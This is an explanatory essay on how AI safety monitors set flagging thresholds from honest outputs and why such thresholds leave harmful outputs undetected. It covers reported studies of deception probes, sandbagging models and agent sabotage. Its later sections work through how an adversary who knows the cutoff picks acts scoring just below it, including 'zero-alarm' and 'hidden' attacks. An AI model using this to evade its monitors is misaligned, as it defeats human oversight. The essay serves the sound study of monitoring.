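# Exploitable gaps in suspicion thresholds set from honest model outputs

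## How a suspicion threshold is set from honest outputs

A monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system and checks its inputs or outputs. It gives each item a suspicion score, which is higher when the item looks more like misuse, sabotage or some other harm. The operator picks a threshold and steps in when a score reaches it, by refusing the request, blocking the command or sending the case to a person. The threshold determines both how often the monitor interrupts honest users and how much harm it misses, but operators usually set it using only honest outputs, meaning outputs with no harmful intent or effect. They collect a sample of these outputs and set the threshold so that it flags a small share of them, often 1%.

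### What monitors score, and with what

Monitors differ in how much they read before giving a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes monitors that read only the user's request to detect people who want help with a cyberattack, so the "honest outputs" for these monitors are benign requests. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) score the request together with the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that allows or blocks each risky command of the company's coding agent before the command runs. The monitor in *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) gives one score to an entire agent run, including every tool call. A budget that allows flagging 1% of honest actions imposes a much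 heavier burden than one that allows flagging 1% of honest runs, since one run can hold hundreds of actions.

The score can come from a text classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to return a probability of harm for any text. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known classifiers.

Another option is to use a general language model as a judge, which takes instructions and the material to be judged and outputs a verdict or a number. Ben-Levi and colleagues' judges give a number from 0 to 100. The Gemini judges that Kramár and colleagues tested output only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust. The team could only reword the instructions, and when they tried eight other prompts, those that lowered false alarms raised misses, and vice versa.

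While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the result over all tokens. A probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

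### The procedure

Whatever produces the scores, the steps that follow are the same. The operator collects honest outputs, the calibration set, and runs the monitor on all of them. Then the operator sorts the scores from highest to lowest:

s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ

The budget α is the largest share of honest outputs that the operator is willing to flag. The threshold is sₖ, the kth highest of the n honest scores, where k is αn rounded down. With 10,000 honest outputs and a budget of 1%, k is 100. If the 100th highest score is 0.83, then 100 honest outputs score 0.83 or more and trigger a flag, and the other 9,900 pass. The operator then keeps the threshold fixed and applies it to all later outputs.

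Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds this way for seven monitors. Each monitor's threshold was the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and it stayed fixed through every test. Using the same flag rate makes the monitors comparable, even though a score of 0.83 from a probe can't be compared directly with 0.83 from a text classifier.

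Tied scores limit which false-alarm rates an operator can choose. If a judge scores in whole numbers, 60 of 10,000 honest outputs might score 80 or more and 240 might score 79 or more. The operator can then have a false-alarm rate of 0.6% or 2.4%, but nothing in between. A monitor may also score an output repeatedly as it grows. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study monitors that raise the alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold. For these monitors, the operator sets the threshold using the score of the most suspicious step in each honest run.

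The threshold also depends on very few of the calibration outputs. In the worked example, the lower 9,900 scores could all change without moving the threshold, as long as they stayed below 0.83. The highest-scoring 1% of honest outputs set it, and these tend to come from unusual requests, such as the security researcher's question or the chemistry student's. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of honest questions about cybersecurity, so including more such questions in the calibration set would raise the threshold. With a small calibration set, the threshold depends on even fewer outputs. Ben-Levi and colleagues calibrated on 620 honest runs with a 5% budget, which puts the threshold at about the 31st highest score; a 1% budget would have put it at about the sixth. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with very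 unequal class sizes, points out that even a threshold that meets the budget exactly on the sample can exceed it in the wider population.

### Why honest outputs

Harmful outputs are hard to find, which makes it difficult to set the threshold from them instead, at a level low enough to catch 95% of them. To test its action classifier, Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees but only 52 real dangerous actions, since each of those required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a live session and somebody to notice. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. By the usual formula for sampling error, the 0.4% figure is accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The 17% figure, about nine misses in 52, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

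There may be no real examples of deliberate sabotage by the AI system itself, in which case a threshold can't be set from a quantile of their suspicion scores. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of its internal coding-agent runs, and no real case reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

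Developers also manufacture harmful examples instead, but the detection rate then depends on who made the examples and how. The same Anthropic classifier that missed 17% of real dangerous actions missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%. These figures may all be correct, since each measures detection on a different set of examples. Honest traffic, by contrast, is one definite population that the operator can sample.

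### The Neyman-Pearson idea

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied the theory behind the procedure in 1933. They considered a test that can go wrong in two ways, where one error deserves priority. Their advice was to cap the rate of that error and then, within the cap, make the other as rare as possible. For a monitor the cap goes on false alarms:

maximise P(flag | harmful), subject to P(flag | honest) ≤ α

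Ben-Levi and colleagues state their goal in this form. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) extends to classifiers, gives the solution when both distributions are known. If f₀(x) is the probability that an honest source produces output x, and f₁(x) is the probability that a harmful one does, the best possible rule flags x whenever the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is above some constant. The honest distribution and the budget α determine that constant.

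An operator who calibrates on honest outputs has a good estimate of how honest scores are distributed but usually no idea of f₁. Part of the optimality result holds even without f₁. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so the lowest threshold within the false-alarm budget catches at least as many harmful outputs as any higher threshold on the same score. But flagging the highest scores is the best use of that budget only if the suspicion score rises with the ratio f₁/f₀, which nobody can check without knowing f₁. If harmful outputs bunched in a middle range of scores where honest ones are scarce, a rule that flagged that range would catch more of them than the threshold would at the same false-alarm rate.

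Even when both distributions are known, the lemma guarantees only the best available detection rate, which may still be poor. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows this with data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, where the uncapped error is large.

Developers usually use harmful examples to build and test a monitor, but not to set its threshold. Ben-Levi and colleagues used 200 malicious agent runs to develop their monitor's scoring and 1,037 others to test the monitor. They set the threshold using only the 620 honest runs.

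### Reading the result

A table of counts can define most of the terms. The numbers here are invented. They cover the 10,000 honest outputs from before and 200 harmful ones that a test team wrote.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest outputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest outputs that the monitor flags, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, here 120 in 200, or 60%. It is also called recall or the true-positive rate in machine learning, and power in statistics. The two rates at the threshold in use are the monitor's operating point. Changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither gives the share of alarms that are real. If one output in 10,000 is harmful,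 the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.6 true ones per 10,000 outputs.

Papers often also report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing scorers but a poor guide to how a scorer performs at any particular threshold. In the table above, the 120 flagged harmful outputs each outscore at least 99% of the honest ones, but the 80 missed ones could score anywhere from just under the threshold to the bottom of the scale, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.594 to 0.996.

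This happens with real monitors too. Karne tested several on 647 harmful requests in indirect wording. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 and flagged 54% of the requests at its 1% threshold. gpt-oss-safeguard, a judge that reads a written policy, flagged 59% despite a lower AUROC of 0.86, so choosing between the two by AUROC would have meant picking the one that caught fewer requests.

### Two practices from 2026

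Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving information it should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each flag causes a refusal, so the budget for false flags has to be small. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the previous generation, reported 0.38% more refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues count that among the reasons the older system was hard to deploy. They set their own thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat.

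On Anthropic's production traffic, the same setting gave rates of 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older design and 0.038% for the new classifier that scores the whole exchange. The WildChat pool was a serviceable stand-in for this traffic, but the budgeted and actual rates differed by a factor of up to about two and a half, even before honest scores had time to drift.

In a two-stage version, the team used both honest and harmful data. A first classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a better one. A first-stage flag leads to more computation but not a refusal, so the team set that threshold from harmful data, low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (attacks by testers on the company's own system). About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, whose threshold the team set from honest data in the usual way.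 The final system uses a probe as its first stage. In December 2025 it ran for a month on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05%. This calibration doesn't measure how many attacks get through, so the team also used human testers. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew detailed answers to most of the eight forbidden questions.

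Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the threshold using both honest requests and attacks, rather than fixing a false-positive rate in advance. They pick the threshold with the lowest weighted average of the error rates, where false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. One more percentage point of false alarms therefore counts as much as ten more points of misses. The weights are a judgement, and the threshold depends on them. In an earlier version, misses had a weight of 1, and the type of probe the team later selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short requests and missed 17% of short attacks. With the weight at 5, the figures were 0.7% and 9%.

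Unlike the quantile rule, this method penalizes missed attacks. It therefore needs a collection of attacks, and the threshold doesn't account for kinds of attack missing from that collection. DeepMind set its threshold using short, plainly worded attacks. When a Gemini model rewrote such attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

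## What a false-positive budget leaves undetected

A threshold set from honest outputs fixes one error rate and leaves the other free. Let F₀(t) be the share of honest outputs that score below t, and F₁(t) the share of harmful outputs that do. The operator picks t so that

1 − F₀(t) = α

and then knows that about a share α of later honest outputs will trigger a flag, provided they resemble the calibration set. The detection rate is 1 − F₁(t). Since F₁ plays no part in the choice of t, any detection rate from 0 to 100% is compatible with the same threshold and the same budget.

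When harmful outputs are rare, an operator can't tell from the flag rate whether a monitor is catching them. With a 1% false-positive budget and one harmful output in 10,000, a monitor that catches every harmful output flags 1.01% of traffic, and one that catches none flags 1.00%, so both appear to be on budget.

### An example with normal distributions

Suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 1% threshold is then 2.33, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. Suppose also that harmful scores have the same spread but a higher mean μ. The detection rate is

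1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If harmful outputs have a mean of 3, the threshold lies 0.67 standard deviations below that mean and the monitor flags 75% of them. If their mean is 1.4, the threshold lies 0.93 standard deviations above it and the monitor flags about 18%. Yet an output with a score of 1.4 is far from ordinary, since it scores higher than 92% of honest outputs. It just doesn't score higher than 99% of them.

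In this model the AUROC is Φ(μ/√2), so the two measures can stand side by side:

| Mean of harmful scores | AUROC | Detection at 0.1% budget | Detection at 1% | Detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 0.84 | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 2.33 | 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 46% | 75% | 96% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of all harmful outputs at a 1% budget. This is because AUROC is the detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and budgets of 1% and below make up only one hundredth of that average. The rest covers thresholds that few operators would choose, where the monitor would interrupt 5%, 30% or 80% of honest users.

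The mismatch can be much worse when honest scores have a long upper tail. Suppose 2% of honest outputs, perhaps questions from security researchers, score above every harmful output, and the other 98% score below every harmful output. The AUROC is 0.98, but the threshold that flags 1% of honest outputs falls within that top 2%, so it catches no harmful outputs. In general, a detector with any AUROC up to 0.99 can miss every harmful output at a 1% false-positive rate.

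### Harmful requests that the model would answer

Karne measured the gap for monitors that score requests. A missed request does harm only if the model then answers it, so the study separated answered requests from refused ones. It took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent, and sent them to Gemma-4-31B-IT, one of Google's open models. The study classified each version from eight responses, counting it as answered if at least one complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

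Seven monitors scored the same requests at their 1% WildChat thresholds. Four were text classifiers or judges, and two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the average for known harmful prompts and the average for known harmless ones. Their results on the indirect versions were:

| Monitor | AUROC, all 647 requests | Detection, refused requests | Detection, answered requests |
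|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answers, which are the ones that matter. The attention probe has one of the best AUROCs in the table but caught only about a fifth of these requests. Direct wording raised detection without removing the difference. On the direct versions, gpt-oss-safeguard had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 78% of the refused requests but 39% of the answered ones. Detection was higher again for most monitors on the blunt versions, but those figures come from only 12 answered requests. The gpt-oss-safeguard numbers also need some caution, because its scores are so close to 1 that the threshold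 lies within a hundred-millionth of 1, and its verdict changed on between 17% and 25% of requests from one run to the next. Karne therefore reports majority votes over three runs.

Two checks in the study count against the explanation that Gemma answers the milder requests and the monitors rightly let those through. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful, judging it as an answer to the original request. The monitors missed between 153 and 321 of the 344. Karne also split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in every category the four text monitors, taken together, caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The result was similar for a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered more requests than Gemma did. The best of the four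 monitors let through 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only in softer wording.

The model's activations may explain why the same requests get past both its own refusals and the monitors. Karne measured where each request fell on the line from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, in standard deviations of the benign requests. On this "harm reading", answered requests averaged between +1.2 and +1.5 at all three levels of wording, while refused requests averaged between +3.1 and +4.9. The threshold that flags 1% of benign requests was +2.1, between the two groups' averages.

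These numbers are close to the invented ones above. If readings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a cut at 2.11 would catch 19% of answered indirect requests, whose mean reading is 1.22, and 83% of refused ones, whose mean is 3.06. The real figures were 24% and 66%, because readings varied more among harmful requests than among benign ones.

Monitors that read only text have a similar weakness. Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect requests toward those for blunt requests, by the average difference between the two, without changing the text. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. When the part of the shift along the guard's own harm direction was removed, the guard still flagged 85%. This was one intervention on one guard, but it fits the idea that both the guard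 and the model it protects respond to bluntness as well as to harm.

The misses are requests that the model fails to refuse and the monitors fail to flag. Nobody used a monitor's scores to pick requests below the threshold, as an adversary who knows the cutoff could. How often such misses would occur in practice is harder to say, because only 14 of the 647 requests were indirect in their original form, and the benchmarks don't show how people with harmful aims usually write.

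### Larger budgets, more monitors and another honest sample

An operator can raise the budget to miss fewer requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, WildGuard missed 298 at a budget of 0.1%, 177 at 1% and 39 at 10%. WildGuard evidently scored the harmful requests just below the threshold. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272 at 10%, so its operator would interrupt one honest user in ten and catch about a fifth of the 344 requests.

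Adding monitors under the same budget helped even less. If a system flags a request whenever any of its monitors does, the false alarms add up, so each monitor needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%. All seven monitors together missed 184 of the 344, while the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. Averaging the scores of two monitors did better than the best single one for only one of the 21 pairs.

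The choice of honest requests considerably affected how many requests were missed. Karne reset all the thresholds using prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. The WildChat thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of these prompts, so a 1% budget on LMSYS required higher thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With the higher thresholds, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330 instead of 245. Both sets of thresholds meet the 1% budget on the prompts used to set them, but an operator who used LMSYS would let through many more answered requests than one who used WildChat. Neither operator could tell from honest scores whether their thresholds were the ones that missed more.

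### Retraining the monitor

Changing the scores themselves helped most. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest, which included 105 that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. Each retrained version got a new threshold set to flag 1% of WildChat. Without retraining, the guard caught 24% of the 105. Training on the requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%.

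That last version wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because every indirect request in its training data was labeled "unsafe". Karne then added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data, which cut these false alarms to 1.1% and left detection at 89%. On 24 benchmarks not used in training, average detection rose from 44% for the original guard to 55%.

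The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On XSTest, a set of 250 such prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones barely changed that rate and erased the gains on the outside benchmarks. A better version combined harmless requests containing violent words, again in three wordings, with a penalty for moving harmless scores away from their old values. It had 4.8% false alarms on XSTest and 88% detection, though it did worse on requests that use persuasion.

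The 89% version flagged only 0.8% of 2,000 fresh WildChat prompts, which was within its budget, but it flagged almost one in ten harmless prompts of a particular kind. A false-positive budget limits only the average over the calibration traffic, so a retrained monitor can shift its false alarms onto a minority of honest users without exceeding the budget. Even so, the trade-off was better than with a larger budget. When the untouched guard's budget rose to 10%, it caught 68% of the 105 requests, and its false alarms on XSTest reached 11.2%.

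### Failures unlike the training examples

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) scored whole conversations, including the answers, to test how well a monitor recognises kinds of failure that were absent from its training. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many safety examples that outsiders cannot tell which failures are new to them. The team therefore trained its own guards on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They set each threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the kind seen in training, or about 22.

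With a false-positive budget of 1%, a guard built on the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations that resembled its training data, but an average of 38.8% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. Raising the budget from 0.5% to 2%, which allows four times as many false alarms, increased that average from 33.7% to 44.1%.

The normal model predicts a faster rise. If harmful scores followed a single bell curve with 33.7% above the 0.5% threshold, 43% would be above the 1% threshold and 54% above the 2% threshold. The real average rises slowly because it combines kinds of failure with very different scores. The guard caught 82.7% of answers that try to control the user, 49.9% of extreme flattery, 46.3% of jailbroken answers and 37.1% of scheming. It caught 2.8% of conversations where the assistant hides its use of a tool and 0.6% of those where it lies about a missing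 tool or a failed call. It caught almost none of the 1,998 conversations with deliberately insecure code.

The two lowest figures are below 1%. Flagging conversations at random would have caught more at the same budget. The guard's scores for insecure code and false claims about tools were less likely to cross the threshold than its scores for safe conversations, so a modest increase in the budget would catch little more in those two categories.

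The long honest tail from the earlier example also appeared in this benchmark. The team asked ordinary instruction-following models to rate each conversation against written principles. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model occasionally rated a safe conversation very poorly, and those few ratings pushed the threshold so far out that the method caught only 18.2% of the unfamiliar failures. With each of the other five models the team tried, the method caught 0.0% of unsafe conversations, even those of the familiar kind.

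Feng and colleagues also looked for conversations that were merely unusual. They measured how far the guard's activations for a conversation lay from those for safe training conversations, and added this distance to the guard's score. This raised average detection by four to six percentage points. However, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of a set of safe conversations in Swahili, because none of the safe examples used to set its threshold were in that language. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance reduced this to 7.6%. As with the retrained Qwen3Guard, a 1% false-positive budget set on one body of honest material was a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on another.

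### Deceptive answers and sabotage by agents

Much of the optimism about monitors that score outputs themselves comes from probes that detect lies. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations of a language model instructed to be honest or to deceive. They set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of control responses, which are ordinary answers to ordinary instructions. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites an AUROC of 0.999 for this work on Llama 3.3 70B. The reported detection rate at the 1% threshold was at least 96%.

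That second figure did not replicate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrates the threshold, and when they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The same probe now missed more than one lie in four, rather than at most one in 25. AUROC would not show this kind of mistake because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

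Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also tried this type of probe on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to conceal something, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. The probe's median AUROC was 0.91 on models that lied because a prompt told them to, and 0.75 on the fine-tuned models. An AUROC of 0.75 still looks useful, but balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest outputs that pass, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. If about 1% of honest answers crossed the threshold in both tests, the detection rates would be roughly 71% and 5%. The 5% is close to the 8 or 9% that the normal model predicts for an AUROC of 0.75 at a 1% budget.

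A probe can fail when the kind of deception changes. Kumar trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models as they answered factual questions, either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods, and got AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new questions of the same type. On answers that contradicted what the model seemed to believe, the probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.147, meaning it scored a deceptive answer above an honest one only about one time in seven. Probes trained only on plain answers also failed when the style changed, for example to sarcasm or slang, but more varied training data fixed this, restoring an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles that were new to the probe.

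Better probes exist for agents. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model had knowingly said something false, then applied them to agents with an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task. The probes score each step the agent takes, so the 1% budget applies to steps here. In SHADE-Arena, one of the two test environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions had 97.7%. But on the largest Qwen model in the study, a probe at the 1% threshold flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in sabotage runs, counted from the first harmful step, than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The team set each threshold using the same honest steps on which it tested the monitors, so the false-positive rate was 1% by construction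 and could be higher on new tasks.

The same work contains an odd case in which AUROC was a very poor guide to detection. The team trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. The model behaved normally towards free-tier customers but also denied the goal to them. For those denials, the AUROC was 0.75, yet the probe flagged only 2%, the same rate as for honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free-tier customers. If so, the denial isn't a lie and the probe was right not to flag it. Still, anyone who had seen only the AUROC would have expected the probe to flag these denials more often than honest answers.

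## How an adversary responds to a known cutoff

The detection rates reported so far come from fixed collections of harmful outputs. An adversary who knows the threshold can choose an act after it is set. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of 100 kinds of harmful act. Its detection rate is 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, but an adversary who knows which kind it misses will use only that kind, and the monitor will catch none of those acts.

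### The best response to a threshold

Let the adversary pick one act a. The act does harm h(a) unless the monitor flags it, and it gets a score S(a), which may be partly random. The defender's loss at threshold t is the largest expected harm that escapes:

L(t) = max over a of h(a) × P(S(a) < t)

A detection rate averages over the acts in a test set, giving a trivial act the same weight as a catastrophic one. L(t) depends only on the act with the best combination of harm and chance of escape. Adding a thousand easily caught acts to the test set would therefore raise the detection rate without changing L(t). The operator and the adversary are in what game theorists call a sequential or Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before choosing a reply (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019, *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*). The operator moves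 first, by fixing t.

The normal distribution from the previous section gives a worked example. The 1% threshold is 2.33. Let an act of harm h score h plus noise from a standard normal distribution, so that an act of harm 0 scores like an honest output. The expected undetected harm is then h × Φ(2.33 − h):

| Harm of the act | Chance of escaping | Expected undetected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% | 0.91 |
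| 1.5 | 80% | 1.19 |
| 1.9 | 67% | 1.26 |
| 2.33 | 50% | 1.16 |
| 3.0 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 5% | 0.19 |

The adversary does best near h = 1.9, where expected undetected harm peaks at about 1.26. If the operator had tested the monitor on equal numbers of acts of harm 3 and harm 4, perhaps because testers like to write blatant examples, they would have measured a detection rate of 85% and an average undetected harm of 0.47 per act. The monitor detects the adversary's chosen act 33% of the time, and the act's expected undetected harm is more than two and a half times the test average.

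A larger false-positive budget reduces the loss, but by less than a fixed test set suggests, because the adversary changes its act when the threshold moves:

| Budget | Detection of an act of harm 3 | Adversary's choice of h | Detection of that act | Expected undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 2.4 | 25% | 1.81 |
| 1% | 75% | 1.9 | 33% | 1.26 |
| 10% | 96% | 1.3 | 49% | 0.64 |

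Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 10% cuts misses on the fixed act from 54% to 4%, but it cuts the loss caused by an adversary who knows the cutoff by only about two thirds.

So far a flag has cost the adversary nothing except the failed act. Suppose being caught also costs it c, in the same units as harm. It then maximises

h × Φ(2.33 − h) − c × (1 − Φ(2.33 − h))

The best choice falls to about h = 1.4 with c = 2 and to about h = 0.6 with c = 10, where the monitor catches the act only 4% of the time. If c is above about 14.4, no harmful act is worth the risk. L(t) is therefore a worst case, and an adversary that would lose something if caught does less damage.

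In all of these cases, the adversary's scores spread around 1.9, or around 0.6 for the cautious adversary, rather than clustering just under 2.33. A score of 0.6 is higher than only 73% of honest ones. The adversary aims closer to the threshold when its scores are more predictable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the best target is 2.12 without a penalty and 2.05 with a penalty of 10. With no noise, the adversary aims right at the threshold, whatever the penalty. An operator who looks for a cluster of scores just below the threshold will therefore find an adversary who can predict its score, but will probably miss one who can't.

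### Tax returns and the audit cutoff

A taxpayer knows exactly what income he reports, so tax audits come close to the noiseless case. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, studied a tax authority that audits every return with reported income below a cutoff and none above it. A low reported income corresponds to a high suspicion score.

If the cutoff is $30,000 and the tax rate is 20%, someone who earns $80,000 can report $30,000, save $10,000 in tax and avoid an audit. Someone who earns $31,000 can report the same figure and save $200. Someone who earns $20,000 is certain to be audited and so reports truthfully. Reported incomes should therefore bunch at the cutoff, though this is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement from real returns. The authority cannot tell which returns in the bunch understate income by $1,000 and which by $50,000.

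*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine account, points out that the only people the authority audits are those with no incentive to lie, so the audits bring in no extra revenue. The authority still has to carry them out, because high earners would report even lower incomes if it stopped. If it judged its cutoff by what the audits turned up, it would conclude that nobody cheats. Any operator who examines only flagged cases and finds them all innocent would draw the same conclusion.

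Reinganum and Wilde nevertheless favour cutoffs. For any random audit policy, they find a cutoff policy that does at least as well. When taxes and fines are fixed sums, cutoffs are also the cheapest way to get truthful reports. Under a fixed tax, people have no reason to understate their income down to the cutoff, because their bill would stay the same. Under a percentage tax, everyone above the cutoff pays tax on the cutoff figure, so the cutoff limits how much they understate, but their income above it goes untaxed.

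The result depends on an authority that announces its policy and sticks to it. Caltech also describes a later model by Michael Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde in which the tax authority announces nothing and audits only when it expects to gain. Incomes are either high or low, and some high earners are willing to lie while others always comply. Having more willing liars changes neither the number of people who lie nor the number of audits. Unlike a fixed threshold, the authority would respond to more suspect low-income reports by auditing more, and willing liars would then lie less often, until an audit was again only just worth its cost.

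### Inspection games

Tax models like these assume that an audit reveals the truth. Arms inspectors can't assume that, because their instruments make errors and can raise false alarms. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of a Neyman-Pearson statistical test. The inspector tests whether the data fit legal behaviour, but the inspected party has some control over the data.

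Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state gains d from a violation that goes undetected and loses b if the inspector detects it. If β is the probability of going undetected, a violation is worth dβ − b(1 − β) on average, so the state stays legal when

β < 1 / (1 + d/b)

If the gain equals the sanction, the inspector has to detect more than half of violations. If the gain is nine times the sanction, it has to detect more than 90%. If the sanction is four times the gain, 20% is enough. The detection rate an inspector needs therefore depends on what the other side stands to win and lose, and measurements of honest outputs don't include that information.

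False alarms harm both parties. If the state always behaved legally, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, which would tempt the state to cheat, so full compliance can't be stable under these rules. Avenhaus changes the rules so that the inspector always inspects, chooses the false-alarm rate, and announces it credibly. A higher false-alarm rate means fewer missed violations. The inspector does best by choosing the lowest rate at which the state no longer gains from a violation.

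Telling the adversary the threshold helps the defender in this case. Operators of AI monitors usually base the false-alarm budget on how many false alarms they can tolerate, whereas Avenhaus's inspector bases it on how many are needed to make violations unprofitable. In the normal example, an adversary with a penalty of 10 commits an act of harm 0.6 when the budget is 1%. Raising the budget slightly above 1.5% lowers the threshold to about 2.16, and no harmful act is then worth the risk to that adversary. No budget deters an adversary who faces no penalty, so the method is useless against someone who can try again under another name.

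### Zero-alarm and hidden attacks

In a water plant or a power grid, sensors send readings to a controller, which adjusts pumps, valves or generators. A common way to detect tampering is to predict each reading from a model of the system and raise an alarm when the reading is too far from the prediction. An attacker who can alter the readings can choose how far to move them.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) defines two kinds of stealthy attack. A zero-alarm attack never pushes the score above the threshold, while a hidden attack causes alarms exactly as often as they occur in normal operation. Hidden attacks are useful to an adversary because operators are used to regular false alarms and might notice if they stopped. This applies only when the attacker controls most of the detector's input. Where one monitor covers thousands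 of users, a single adversary who causes no alarms barely changes the total.

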